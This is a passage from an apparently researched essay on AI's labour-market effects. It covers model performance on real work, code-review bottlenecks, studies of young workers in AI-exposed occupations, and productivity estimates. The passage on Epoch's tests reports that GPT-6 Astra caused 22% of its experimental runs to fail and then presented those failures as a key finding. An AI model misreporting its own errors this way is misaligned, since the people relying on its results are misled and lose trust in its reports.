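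Epoch AI therefore tested models on its own employees' work, such as planning research projects and designing graphics, and held them to the standard it applies to staff. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every task if an employee had submitted it. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including the two in the title, and again none met the standard.

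Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), in *GDPx*, present a harder test, on which the best model scored 12%. It covers fields where they think AI is most valuable, including chip design, law, cybersecurity and trading. They deliberately left out government, insurance and real estate because they expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few sectors that can use it very profitably. If they are right, the early disruption will also be narrower than a list of exposed occupations suggests.

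### Why capable models don't replace workers at once

A model that does a task well most of the time may still save nobody any time. Suppose a task takes a person *H* hours, checking the model's attempt takes *C* hours, and the attempt is good enough with probability *p*. If the person has to redo each failure from scratch, using the model takes

*C* + (1 − *p*)*H*

hours on average. That is less than *H* only if *C* is less than *pH*. For a 25-hour freelance project and a success rate of 15.8%, somebody would have to check the result in under four hours. At 85%, the check could take up to 21 hours and still be worth it. Failed attempts are often useful as drafts, so the formula is a bit harsh, but it shows why modest gains in reliability can matter more than large cuts in price.

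The low price of each attempt matters less than it seems, for the same reason. The Center for AI Safety let Fable 5 spend up to $150 on each project. If every attempt used the whole budget, each acceptable project would cost about $950, compared with an average value of about $600 for the human versions.

Checking is also skilled work. A reviewer has to open and inspect the 3D file to catch the misshapen bathroom. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge to do this and tuned it on earlier models until its scores matched those of human evaluators. When it graded GPT-5.5's projects, it accepted 17.9% of them, almost three times as many as people did. Models are weak at checking this work because they are weak at operating the software used to make it.

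Some of what an employee knows isn't written down anywhere. Hong and colleagues gave Fable 5.1 many examples of Epoch's graphics and asked for a new one in the same style. It produced a chart cluttered with far too much information, while Epoch's designer produced a simple one. Years of comments have presumably taught the designer what to leave out, and the finished examples don't include those comments. This is a small example of the problem Byrnes and Patel raise about models that can't learn on the job.

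When Hong and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra to run a pilot experiment, it set the output length limit too low, so 22% of runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. A person who made this mistake would be told about it and probably wouldn't repeat it.

Liability keeps people in the process even when the model is reliable. If a bridge design or a tax return is wrong, somebody has to take responsibility. A model can't hold a licence or pay damages, so a firm will want a person to sign. The time this takes depends on whether the person checks the work. An engineer who signs a hundred designs a day without reading them meets the formal requirement but takes on a large risk.

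Firms can avoid some of this by sorting tasks by risk. OpenAI's communications team used GPT-5.5 to build an agent that handles low-risk requests for speakers automatically and sends the others to a person. Its finance team used AI to review 24,771 tax forms and finished two weeks sooner than the year before. In both cases AI took over part of the work and people kept the rest, much as the task model assumes.

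### More code, but not much more software

Software should be the easiest place to turn AI's abilities into output, since programmers adopted the tools early and computers can test much of their work. In October 2026, Ars Technica reported on a study of more than 700 firms in which coding agents greatly increased the amount of code firms produced but not the amount of software they shipped (summarized in Slashdot's *AI Coding Agents Generate More Code, But Not More Software* (2026)).

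According to Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), Fiona Chen and James Stratton at Harvard followed 718 firms through software that tracks engineering work. After the firms adopted coding agents, they wrote about 30% more lines of code but didn't complete significantly more of the tasks on their to-do lists.

Most of the extra work seems to have gone into review. Before a firm adds new code to its product, another engineer normally reads it and approves it or asks for changes. *Les agents IA de codage produisent plus de code*, a French news report on the study, says that reviews took 49% longer. Reviewers also asked for nearly twice as many changes to each submission. The submissions hadn't grown, which suggests that their quality was a problem as well as their number. One junior engineer told Chen and Stratton that a single senior colleague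 had to approve every change and could look at the junior's work about once a week.

Chen and Stratton didn't assign agents to firms at random, so something else may have changed at the same time. Some firms had tightened their approval rules after outages, which could explain part of the delay. Even then, that part of the delay would still come from firms trusting new code less.

A larger study found some increase in finished software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, used records of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools. They also ran the same analysis on coding tools without AI, as a check that the method didn't find effects where none should exist. With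 every generation of tools in use, from autocomplete to agents that work unattended, the effect shrinks at each stage:

| Stage of the work | Output relative to no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Saved sets of changes | 2.8 times |
| Submissions for review | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Released versions | 1.3 times |

The two results conflict less than they seem to, because many people on GitHub run their own projects and can release a version whenever they like, while an employee has to wait for approval. The 30% gain is substantial, but much smaller than the 17-fold increase in code.

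Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with "weak links", an old idea in economics. If a product needs every stage, the slowest stage limits the total. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of only 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort that follows, so the limit is tighter than in the examples with researchers and computing power. If AI's output *A* and human effort *H* have equal weight, the result of one stage is

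*Y* = (½*A*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

With one unit of each, *Y* is 1. Doubling *A* raises it by 21%, and an infinite *A* raises it by only 26%.

Customers may be another weak link. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps overall since mid-2025 across four large marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores, but people didn't use new apps any more than before in the first three months after launch. Either many of the additional apps are poor or people haven't found them yet, and the data can't show which. For the translators, an elasticity of demand near zero would turn almost all the extra productivity into fewer hours of work.

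For now, AI may even lengthen working hours. Scientific American's *AI was supposed to save coders time* describes studies in which developers release more software but work longer and fix more problems after release.

These findings could change as AI improves. Demirer and colleagues published in May, and several generations of models have come out since. Their formula also assumes that people do the later stages. If AI could review the code as well as a senior engineer, *H* would no longer be human effort, and the limit would mostly disappear.

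### Electricity or a remote worker

The best-known argument that these changes will take a long time is *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They separate progress in AI methods from building products, deciding to use them, and slowly changing firms and laws to benefit from them. Methods can improve very fast without the other steps speeding up much. For example, passing the bar exam is weak evidence that a model can do a lawyer's job, because lawyers don't spend their days answering exam questions.

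Narayanan and Kapoor's main historical comparison is electricity. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first central power station, electric power did little for factory productivity. A steam-powered factory had one big engine driving all its machines through shafts and belts, and replacing the engine with an electric motor didn't help much. The large gains came after owners gave each machine its own motor, rearranged the building around the flow of work, and trained people to run it differently. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to take decades too. They think adoption will be slowest where mistakes are dangerous, and that people will spend more of their time directing and supervising AI.

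The usual reply is that a sufficiently capable AI would be more like a new employee than a motor. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this argument in *Situational Awareness* in 2024, where he predicted a "drop-in remote worker". Firms already know how to create an account for a remote worker, explain the job, send some work and check the results. They could do the same with a model without rebuilding anything first. Aschenbrenner suggested that the economic effect could come as a jump, because such workers might arrive before firms had finished fitting earlier, clumsier AI into their systems.

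So far the evidence favours Narayanan and Kapoor. The Remote Labor Index tests almost exactly whether a client can use a model as a drop-in worker, and mid-2026 models failed more than four times out of five. Coding agents come closest to Aschenbrenner's description, and the firms that Chen and Stratton followed used them more or less that way. Work then piled up waiting for review, as it would at a firm that hired hundreds of fast but careless juniors without changing anything else.

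But the electricity comparison may not hold for much longer in this kind of work. Reviewers are a bottleneck because the drafts need review. Hong and colleagues had to remove one task, making a basic chart, from their test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that step, which required only a good enough model, not a new building or management theory. If models are almost good enough for many other tasks, they could become good enough for a lot of them within a year or two, after a long period in which AI seemed to make little difference.

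New firms can also avoid this problem. A factory owner in 1900 had to scrap expensive buildings to benefit from electric motors, but a start-up can organise itself around AI from the first day and compete with firms that won't change. This works in software or translation, but much less well in medicine, where newcomers also need licences and premises. Decades seems a reasonable guess for how long hospitals will take to reorganise around AI, but too long for work that consists of exchanging files.

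### How far adoption has got

People have taken up AI far faster than they took up electricity. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that generative AI reached close to 53% of the population within three years of its mass-market launch, faster than the personal computer or the internet. It estimates that by early 2026 Americans were getting $172 billion a year in value from generative AI beyond what they paid for it.

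S&P Global's *The AI and labor landscape 2026* (2026), published in June, found that firms in every region and sector surveyed were still increasing both their use of AI and their planned spending on it. At OpenAI, more than 85% of staff were using its coding agent every week by April, including people in finance and marketing, though an AI company is not a typical business.

Such adoption rates count users but don't measure how much they use AI. A firm where one clerk asks a chatbot about spelling counts the same as one where agents process half the orders. Narayanan and Kapoor made this point about a survey from August 2024, in which 40% of American adults used generative AI but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. That share is surely higher now, but hours of use are still what matter for predicting what happens to jobs.

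### The drunk experts, three years on

Cotton-Barratt's 2023 essay is a good test of the gradual path because it predicted both how capable the models would become and which work they would change. It expected them to be like slightly drunk experts working from home, very fast and for a tiny fraction of the minimum wage.

Cotton-Barratt's price was about right, at least per word. GPT-4 cost about $0.60 for as much text as a person can type in an hour. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a price of $50 per million output tokens, so the same amount of text now costs half as much. But current models write much faster than people type, and they produce a lot of reasoning that nobody reads. Latent.Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), an enthusiastic review, puts the cost of the model working as an AI engineer at just under $6 an hour. That is perhaps ten times the hourly cost of Cotton-Barratt's worker, but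 the model can do far more.

The comparison to drunkenness mostly no longer fits the models. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) finds that their remaining gaps are harder to describe because they are no longer simple errors or invented facts. The comparison to a large force of interns, which Cotton-Barratt said other people preferred, now seems closer. For example, GPT-6 Astra's mistake with its failed runs was one a bright intern might make in the first week.

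He expected the first important effects in expert advice, management and perhaps software. He thought research and what he called executive capacity, the ability to decide how the world should be different and make it so, would matter more but come later. This work requires keeping more in mind and often has no script.

Software work changed first by a wide margin because, as Cotton-Barratt had said, success is easy to measure. Advice also changed early, in that very many people now ask a model before, or instead of, asking a professional. Management has changed more slowly. Cotton-Barratt thought it would be harder than advice because managers have to be reliable and firms are messy, and both have proved to be obstacles.

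His order fits research worst. AI was proving famous conjectures and speeding up AI development while firms were still struggling to get its code through review. He did expect teams of people and AI to do research before AI did it alone, which describes both Alpöge's work on the Riemann hypothesis and the laboratories' own research. He also noted that AI might master different kinds of research at very different times. But he underestimated how much further AI could get in checkable research than in ordinary office work. There is still little sign of AI that can run a company.

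Cotton-Barratt expected the broad social effects in 5 to 10 years, or 2028 to 2033, so it is too early to say he was wrong. But he also thought that much of the necessary technology already existed in 2023 and that people mainly had to find uses for it, which looks mistaken. In autumn 2025 the best AI agents could still complete only one freelance project in 40, and most of the improvement since then has come with new models.

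He put full automation of research and executive work 5 to 15 years away, and expected its effects to overtake the others once it began. The AI Futures Project's latest forecast has AI research automated in 2027, before his range begins. If that happens, many firms will still be deciding who should review the code when AI research is automated.

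## What employment and pay data show so far

A firm that needs fewer people can leave posts empty when staff move on instead of laying anyone off, so the loss falls on applicants who never get an offer. The American evidence from 2026 mostly fits that pattern. AI has had little visible effect on total employment, but far fewer young people work in occupations exposed to it than one would expect from hiring elsewhere. Economists disagree about how much of that shortfall AI has caused.

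### Young workers in exposed occupations

The best-known study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), uses records from ADP, a company that runs payroll for one in six American workers, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026). The study followed a fixed set of firms with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees from January 2021 to June 2026. It ranked occupations by how exposed their tasks are to AI, using ratings made with GPT-4, and split them into five groups.

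They found no widespread displacement. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment at these firms grew by about 6%, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). This gap was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

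The 19% is the gap that opened between young workers' employment in more exposed and less exposed occupations, not the share of young workers who lost their jobs. Nearly half of it comes from growth in the less exposed occupations. If a graduate who couldn't become a programmer took a less exposed job instead, the gap widened twice, because employment fell in the more exposed group and rose in the less exposed one. Across all occupations, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds at these firms fell by only 1.9%.

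The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people into exposed jobs. Young workers in those jobs became less likely to leave or lose them, by at least as much as those in the least exposed jobs. Pay hardly changed with exposure. Starting salaries for young workers show no clear relationship with it, though the records leave out bonuses and shares, which matter most in well-paid exposed jobs.

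The kind of AI use also seems to matter. Anthropic publishes data on whether people in each occupation ask Claude to do a task for them or to help them do it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell most in occupations where people mainly ask Claude to do the task. For this age group, a one-standard-deviation increase in such use was associated with employment growth about 10 percentage points lower, and the effect shrank steadily with age. In occupations where people mainly ask Claude for help, employment was flat or rising. The task model would predict this difference.

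Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces textbook knowledge more easily than knowledge gained through practice. New graduates have mostly textbook knowledge. The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin, because their measure of textbook knowledge stops predicting employment once they account for how many workers in an occupation have degrees.

### Whether AI is the cause

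The study's biggest difficulty is that exposed occupations employ many more graduates. In the least exposed fifth, no occupation has more than 35% graduates. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues allowed for education, the difference between the most and least exposed fifths fell from about 18 percentage points to 9. In a second sample of firms, it fell from 19 points to 6, a gap that could easily be chance.

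Something other than AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, may have hurt young graduates, in which case the smaller number is the better estimate. Or AI may be especially good at what universities teach, in which case allowing for education removes part of AI's effect from the estimate. Data from occupations with few graduates give the second explanation some support. There too, the most exposed jobs shrank while the least exposed grew, and the pattern extended to workers up to age 30.

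The trend also started before ChatGPT. Employment of young workers in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed between 2018–2019 and the middle of 2020, as office work held up better in the pandemic. It has since fallen by about 30 points on the same measure. Roughly the first 13 points undid the pandemic gain, which was gone by November 2022, when ChatGPT was released. The other 17 took it well below its pre-pandemic level, where a simple return to normal should have stopped.

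Nemecek, summarising a study of more than 10 million LinkedIn profiles, reports that people who graduated in 2021 and 2022 entered AI-exposed jobs at lower rates and more slowly than earlier classes. ChatGPT can't explain this change among graduates who were looking for work before its release.

The main rival explanation is interest rates, which the Federal Reserve began raising in March 2022. As Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* recounts, Iscenko and Millet found that job advertisements in exposed occupations started falling that year, before ChatGPT's release, and argued that the timing fits interest rates better than AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that their result barely changes when they allow for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates. But their measure of sensitivity dates from before 2020 and mostly covers industries that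 make goods, so it may not reflect how higher rates affected software firms. A better reply is that the gap kept widening long after rates peaked.

Iscenko and Millet (2026) raise a more basic problem with the age pattern. If an occupation has equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65, and employers hire nobody and lay off nobody for a year, the group aged 22 to 25 loses a quarter of its members, because the 25-year-olds turn 26 and no new 22-year-olds arrive. The older groups stay the same size, because each gains as many people from below as it loses. A hiring freeze that applies equally to every age can therefore look like something that affected young workers in particular.

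This weakens the inference that a fall confined to the young must come from a technology that replaces beginners, though AI could still have caused the freeze. Brynjolfsson and colleagues answer that firms have cut hiring of exposed young workers by more than this ageing effect can explain, and that a similar gap appears among 18- to 21-year-olds and in jobs that don't require a degree.

ADP's clients may also not resemble the rest of the economy. They tend to be larger, with more manufacturers and fewer shops and restaurants. For 2022 to 2024, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a relative decline of 13.2 points in the ADP data, but only 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, with a margin of error that included zero. In a summary of the revised study, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), they trace the difference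 mostly to education, health care and public administration, and partly to changes in how the Census Bureau weights the survey.

The paper presents its results as descriptive and doesn't claim to measure what AI caused. That caution seems right. The gap's continued widening through mid-2026 and its link with the use of AI for automation are hard to explain without AI, but the education and survey comparisons suggest that 19% overstates AI's effect, perhaps by a lot.

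### Graduates in the summer of 2026

If firms have stopped hiring beginners, more recent graduates should be unemployed. Fairlie and Wu (2026) checked for this in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, using the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the official unemployment rate. They studied people aged 22 to 25 who had a bachelor's degree and were no longer in education.

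Unemployment among recent graduates is nearly two percentage points higher in June, July and August than in the rest of the year, because a new class has just started looking for work. Fairlie and Wu therefore compared the summer of 2026 with earlier summers, and recent graduates with older graduates and with young people without degrees. They found no spike in 2026 and no significant rise relative to either group.

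The official unemployment rate leaves out people who want a job but haven't searched for one in the past four weeks, whom Fairlie and Wu call the "sidelined unemployed". Including them raised the rate for recent graduates by nearly two percentage points, but that rate still did not increase significantly in 2026. Across occupations in the summer of 2026, unemployment was somewhat related to how easily people can work from home. Remote work is another possible cause of the decline in junior hiring, since it may make beginners harder to train.

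An insignificant result from a household survey doesn't rule out a moderate effect, because few of the people interviewed are recent graduates. The comparison with earlier summers may also miss a change that was already under way. By Brynjolfsson and colleagues' measure, most of the gap had opened by July 2025, so their results wouldn't predict a sudden jump in 2026. Older graduates also work in exposed occupations. If AI made it harder for them to find work too, comparing recent graduates with older ones would hide part of the effect.

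The unemployment rate doesn't count a graduate who wanted to be an analyst but works in a café. The Census Bureau's *Graduating into Disruption* (2026) instead looks at employment and earnings, grouping graduates by how exposed their degree subject is to AI. For new graduates in the most exposed subjects, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13%, partly because more of them went into lower-paying sectors. Hill (2026), in *A Clearer Picture of AI and the College Job Market*, thinks this strengthens the case that AI plays a role, but points out that technology firms were also cutting back after overhiring.

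The Census result and Fairlie and Wu's conflict less than they seem to, because a small survey could easily miss a fall in employment concentrated in the most exposed subjects. If those subjects account for a fifth of graduates, a 5-point fall in employment in that group lowers employment among all graduates by only one point, and some of those without jobs will have gone back to university or stopped looking for work.

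### Longer searches

*Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak 2026, Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland) finds that since late 2022, unemployment has risen more in occupations whose tasks AI is better able to do, especially among young workers. People in these occupations are taking longer to find new jobs, but they aren't losing or leaving their jobs any faster.

Longer searches can raise unemployment a good deal without a single extra layoff. If a share *s* of employed people lose or leave their jobs each month, and a share *f* of unemployed people find one, the unemployment rate settles at

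*s*/(*s* + *f*)

If 1% of workers become unemployed each month (*s*) and 25% of unemployed people find work each month (*f*), the unemployment rate settles at 3.8% and the average search lasts four months. If *f* drops to 20%, the average search lasts five months and unemployment rises to 4.8%.

The weakness is again that exposed and unexposed occupations differ in other ways. Borovičková and Macaluso, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, tried to estimate how much exposure matters for the country as a whole. In *Worker Types, AI Exposure and the Recent Decline in Job-Finding Rates* (2026), they attribute almost all of the recent rise in unemployment to people leaving unemployment more slowly. People with stable work histories in highly exposed occupations had the largest drop in their chances of finding a job, but there are too few of them to drive the overall decline. In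 *Aggregate or Structural?* (2026), they calculate that less exposed workers account for roughly half of the decline in the job-finding rate since mid-2023, and call AI exposure "an important but not dominant factor". Even the half that comes from exposed workers isn't all due to AI, because whatever slowed hiring in other occupations probably slowed it in theirs too.

An earlier Dallas Fed analysis found that employment of young workers in exposed occupations had fallen mainly because fewer of them went straight from outside the labour force into a job, as students do when they graduate. Layoffs and slow job finding among the unemployed mattered less. Kaymak's results may mean the problem has since spread to people who already had a career, though the two analyses address different enough questions that both patterns could have existed all along.

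There are also some hints of layoffs. Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues (2026), in *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)*, follow claims for unemployment insurance. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite related work by the same team as suggestive evidence that exposed workers with degrees are being laid off at higher rates in California. Insurance claims are useful for detecting layoffs but not reduced hiring, because new graduates who have never worked generally can't claim.

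### The missing office jobs

In November, the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the job market, and RAISE US estimated how many white-collar jobs are missing by extending the 2005 to 2019 growth trend to the present and comparing it with actual employment. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that the trend would have produced about 33.4 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million more than the roughly 31.9 million that exist. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

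The shortfall is measured against a projection of the earlier trend rather than an actual comparison group. White-collar employment did fall by 700,000, but more than half of the shortfall is growth that didn't happen, and its size depends on how long the old trend would have lasted. If employment would have grown about two-thirds of a percentage point a year more slowly after 2019 anyway, there would be no shortfall. The researchers mention higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as other possible causes.

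They also found that, in the year to June 2026, the share of job advertisements for entry-level posts was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average in industries where AI use is widespread. The share hardly changed in the economy as a whole. This is better evidence about AI than the 1.5 million figure, because a general hiring slump should have shown up in other industries too. But advertisements don't measure hiring directly, and firms may only have changed how they advertise.

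Boak (2026) reports in *AI is plowing through the workplace* that RAISE US has more than $500 million to spend on retraining workers, and that its partners include Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation. Because the organisation was founded to deal with AI job losses, it has an incentive to find them, but that doesn't make its numbers wrong.

### Studies that find little or nothing

The Yale Budget Lab, a policy research centre, regularly repeats its analysis of AI's effects on jobs. On October 14, 2026, it again found no connection between AI use and either employment or unemployment, and no clear sign that AI was changing the mix of occupations, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). If AI were automating jobs on a large scale, the share of workers in the most exposed jobs should fall, and the share of unemployed people who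 come from those jobs should rise. The first edition of the analysis, in 2025, found neither change, according to Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse*.

This is good evidence against mass replacement, but such a broad test would probably miss what Brynjolfsson and colleagues found. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of their sample, and about 57% of them worked in exposed occupations in November 2022. A 21-point shortfall in that group comes to at most 0.10 × 0.57 × 0.21, or about 1.2%, of all employment, and less if some of them found work elsewhere.

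*Labor market impacts of AI*, which Anthropic published in March 2026, draws on data about how people use Claude. It finds no systematic rise in unemployment among highly exposed workers since late 2022, but suggestive evidence that hiring of younger workers has slowed in exposed occupations. Anthropic measured exposure by the tasks people actually use AI for, which are still a fraction of the tasks it could do. That avoids guessing what AI might be able to do, but use of one company's product is an imperfect guide to AI use in general. Anthropic also sells the technology, so its finding about slower hiring, which isn't in its interest, deserves a little more weight than its finding about unemployment.

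These two analyses are in some tension with Kaymak's. One difference is that the Yale Budget Lab and Anthropic look at how much people use AI in each occupation, while Kaymak looks at what AI is able to do. If AI caused the higher unemployment, the increase should be at least as clear where people use AI most. Firms might be hiring less because they expect to automate jobs soon, which would explain the different results, but nobody has shown this.

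In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI in late 2023 and 2024, and linked their answers to detailed government records of pay and hours. They compared workers who used chatbots with those who didn't, and workers whose employers encouraged chatbot use with those whose employers didn't. Users saved about 3% of their working time on average. The researchers found no significant effect on pay or hours in any occupation and could rule out average effects larger than 1%.

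That result is much more precise than any of the American ones, and it is based on how people actually used AI. But it covers the chatbots of 2023 and 2024, which could not do a day's programming on their own. The study mainly follows people who already had jobs, and the American studies also find that AI has had little effect on such workers.

### How one lost opening appears in the data

Much of the disagreement comes from counting different things. Suppose a company used to hire ten graduates a year as junior analysts and now hires none. Of the ten it would have hired this year, three become teaching assistants, two work in cafés, two go back to university, two keep looking for work, and one gives up looking but would still like a job.

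| What a study counts | Change |
|---|---|
| Young people employed in exposed occupations | 10 fewer |
| Young people employed anywhere | 5 fewer |
| Young people wanting a job, searching or not | 3 more |
| Young people officially unemployed | 2 more |
| People laid off | none |

Brynjolfsson and colleagues' measure would count all ten, plus the five who took less exposed jobs, because they raised employment in the comparison group. Fairlie and Wu would find two or three. Someone studying layoffs would find nothing, as would someone studying pay within each occupation, since the remaining analysts earn what they did before. The five who took other work probably earn less than they would have as analysts, which is how new graduates' earnings can fall by 13% in the Census data while salaries in exposed occupations hold steady.

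Nobody in this example would count toward unemployment in an exposed occupation either, because surveys normally classify unemployed people by their last job, and a graduate who has never worked doesn't have one. Kaymak's finding mostly reflects analysts who left or lost a job and can't get another because the same company isn't hiring.

Nearly all the studies can be right about what they measured, but their estimates of the effect's size differ. The large difference between ADP's payroll data and the American Community Survey is still partly unexplained.

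### The national figures

American unemployment was 4.2% in September 2026 and had stayed between 4.1% and 4.3% since March. Employers added 29,000 jobs that month, compared with an average of 45,000 over the previous twelve months, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Job Growth Cools as Research Flags Slower Hiring for Young Workers* (2026). Axios' *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026) gives the economy's annual growth rate for that quarter as 4.3%. Output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher than a year earlier, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' November release. Employees' pay and benefits were 49.6% of gross domestic income, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). If that continues, 2026 will be the first year since 1929 in which this measure of the labour share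 is below half.

To see how mass replacement would change these figures, suppose AI took over the work of one in twenty employees within a year. Suppose also that total output and everyone else's pay stayed on their previous course, and that everyone who lost a job kept looking for a new one.

| Measure | Latest figure | With 5% of employees replaced in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | 4.2% | about 9% |
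| Growth in output per hour over a year | 2.1% | about 7.5% |
| Labour share | 49.6% | about 47% |

Unemployment has not changed in this way, but it can stay low for reasons that have little to do with demand for workers. Adding 45,000 jobs a month means growth of only about 0.3% a year, which can hold the unemployment rate steady only if the number of people wanting work is also barely growing. Retirement and lower immigration both slow that growth. Young people who stay in education or stop searching also keep the rate down. Although the overall rate is stable, the Minneapolis Fed's *Are Americans still looking?* (2026) finds that, for most groups by age and education, a larger share of the unemployed has been out of work for a long time than before the pandemic, and that graduates' advantage is shrinking.

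Output per hour is the hardest figure to reconcile with mass replacement. If machines were doing the work of many people once paid to do it, the same output would take far fewer hours. Output per hour grew by 2.1%, which is ordinary and at the low end of its range over the past two years. Some gains may be missing from the statistics, or may come later, since firms spend hours reorganising before they benefit. At the software firms Chen and Stratton studied, for example, extra code piled up waiting for review. Even a sharp rise wouldn't have to come from AI, because output per hour also jumps in recessions that hit low-productivity firms hardest.

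Output growth is less useful. In the example it doesn't change, because AI produces what the replaced workers used to. In reality it could rise if those workers found other work, or fall if they stopped spending. The 4.3% is also one quarter's growth expressed as a yearly rate, and Axios attributes its upward revision partly to business investment in building AI. A new data centre adds to output while it is under construction, whether or not the models it later runs replace anybody.

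Only the labour share has moved as it would if AI were replacing workers. But it falls whenever hourly pay grows more slowly than output per hour, even if no workers are replaced. If output per hour grows by 2.1% in a year and hourly pay grows by 1%, both measured in the same prices, a labour share of 50% falls to about 49.5%. The AI boom could also lower it directly, since chip makers earn large profits with few employees. The measure excludes what self-employed people earn from their own work, so it falls when employees leave to work for themselves.

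## What a gradual path would do to growth, wages and policy

In 2024, Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise American productivity by at most 0.71% in total over ten years. In some models where AI can do all human work, the economy grows by 18% a year. Neither result requires AI more capable than people. They differ because they are based on very different assumptions about how much work AI will do.

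### A cautious estimate

Acemoglu's calculation has a simple form:

productivity gain = share of output affected × cost saving

If translation makes up 2% of an economy's costs and AI makes it 50% cheaper, the economy can produce the same output for 1% less. Productivity here means total factor productivity, which is how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital.

Acemoglu started from an estimate that 19.9% of tasks are exposed to AI. He assumed that firms would find it profitable to use AI for 23% of those within ten years, a share he took from a study of computer vision. Early studies of call-centre workers and of writing tasks suggested that AI saves 27% of labour costs on average, and labour accounts for 57% of the cost of exposed tasks. Multiplying these gives

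0.199 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57 ≈ 0.7%

He then lowered the estimate to about 0.55%, because some tasks are harder for AI to learn.

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) repeats the calculation with newer inputs. In the experiment behind it, more than 500 professionals did consulting, data analysis and management tasks, some with help from one of 13 models. Those with AI earned 81% more per minute, and each year of model progress cut the time per task by about 8%. Five more years of that progress would make workers 175% more productive than they are without AI. The paper also assumes that firms can profitably use AI for every exposed task, and gets a gain of about 20% over ten years (0.199 × 1.751 × 0.57).

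That figure is too high, because the formula takes a cost saving, which can't exceed 100%. Someone who is 175% more productive finishes a task in 36% of the time, which saves 64%. With that correction, the gain is about 7%.

The table shows how much the answer depends on the inputs. The last two rows are illustrative and assume that today's models can help with two or three times as many tasks as Acemoglu's source estimated. Every row uses his labour share of 57%.

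| Inputs | Tasks exposed | Profitable share | Labour cost saved | Gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, 2024 | 19.9% | 23% | 27% | 0.7% |
| Same, but every exposed task is profitable | 19.9% | 100% | 27% | 3.1% |
| Newer saving, corrected | 19.9% | 100% | 64% | 7.2% |
| Illustrative, 2026 models | 40% | 60% | 50% | 6.8% |
| Illustrative, better models | 60% | 80% | 64% | 17.5% |

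Acemoglu's 23% now looks much too low for office work, since an hour of a model's work costs a few dollars. A saving of 50% is reasonable for exposed tasks because a widely used measure counts a task as exposed if AI could halve the time it takes without lowering its quality, according to *The Jagged Global Economy* (2026). But the same paper notes that people in several occupations use AI far less than their theoretical exposure suggests.

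The experiment also gives a reason for caution, because people using the best models made the models' work worse. On a scale from 0 to 7, people working alone averaged 3.5 and people with AI averaged 4.3, while the best models scored above 6 when nobody edited their work. The experiment also found no statistically significant speed-up on tasks that required several steps and outside tools, though the models provided had no access to tools. According to the revised version of *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), Acemoglu said in an October 2026 interview that agentic AI had arrived faster than he expected but that firms were still slow to use it in production.

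A gain of 6.8% over ten years adds about 0.7 percentage points to growth each year. The Congressional Budget Office, which makes the US government's official budget projections, assumes AI will add only 0.1 points a year to productivity growth in nonfarm businesses over the next decade. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) examines scenarios in which AI adds a further 0.5 or 1 point.

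The formula counts only the gains from AI making existing tasks cheaper. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects that this excludes the most important effects, especially faster research, which could double productivity growth even if AI only let scientists make greater use of computing. The formula is also accurate only for fairly small changes. If AI could do most of the work in an economy, prices and wages would change so much that today's cost shares would no longer be a guide to the gains.

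### Why wages could rise and then fall

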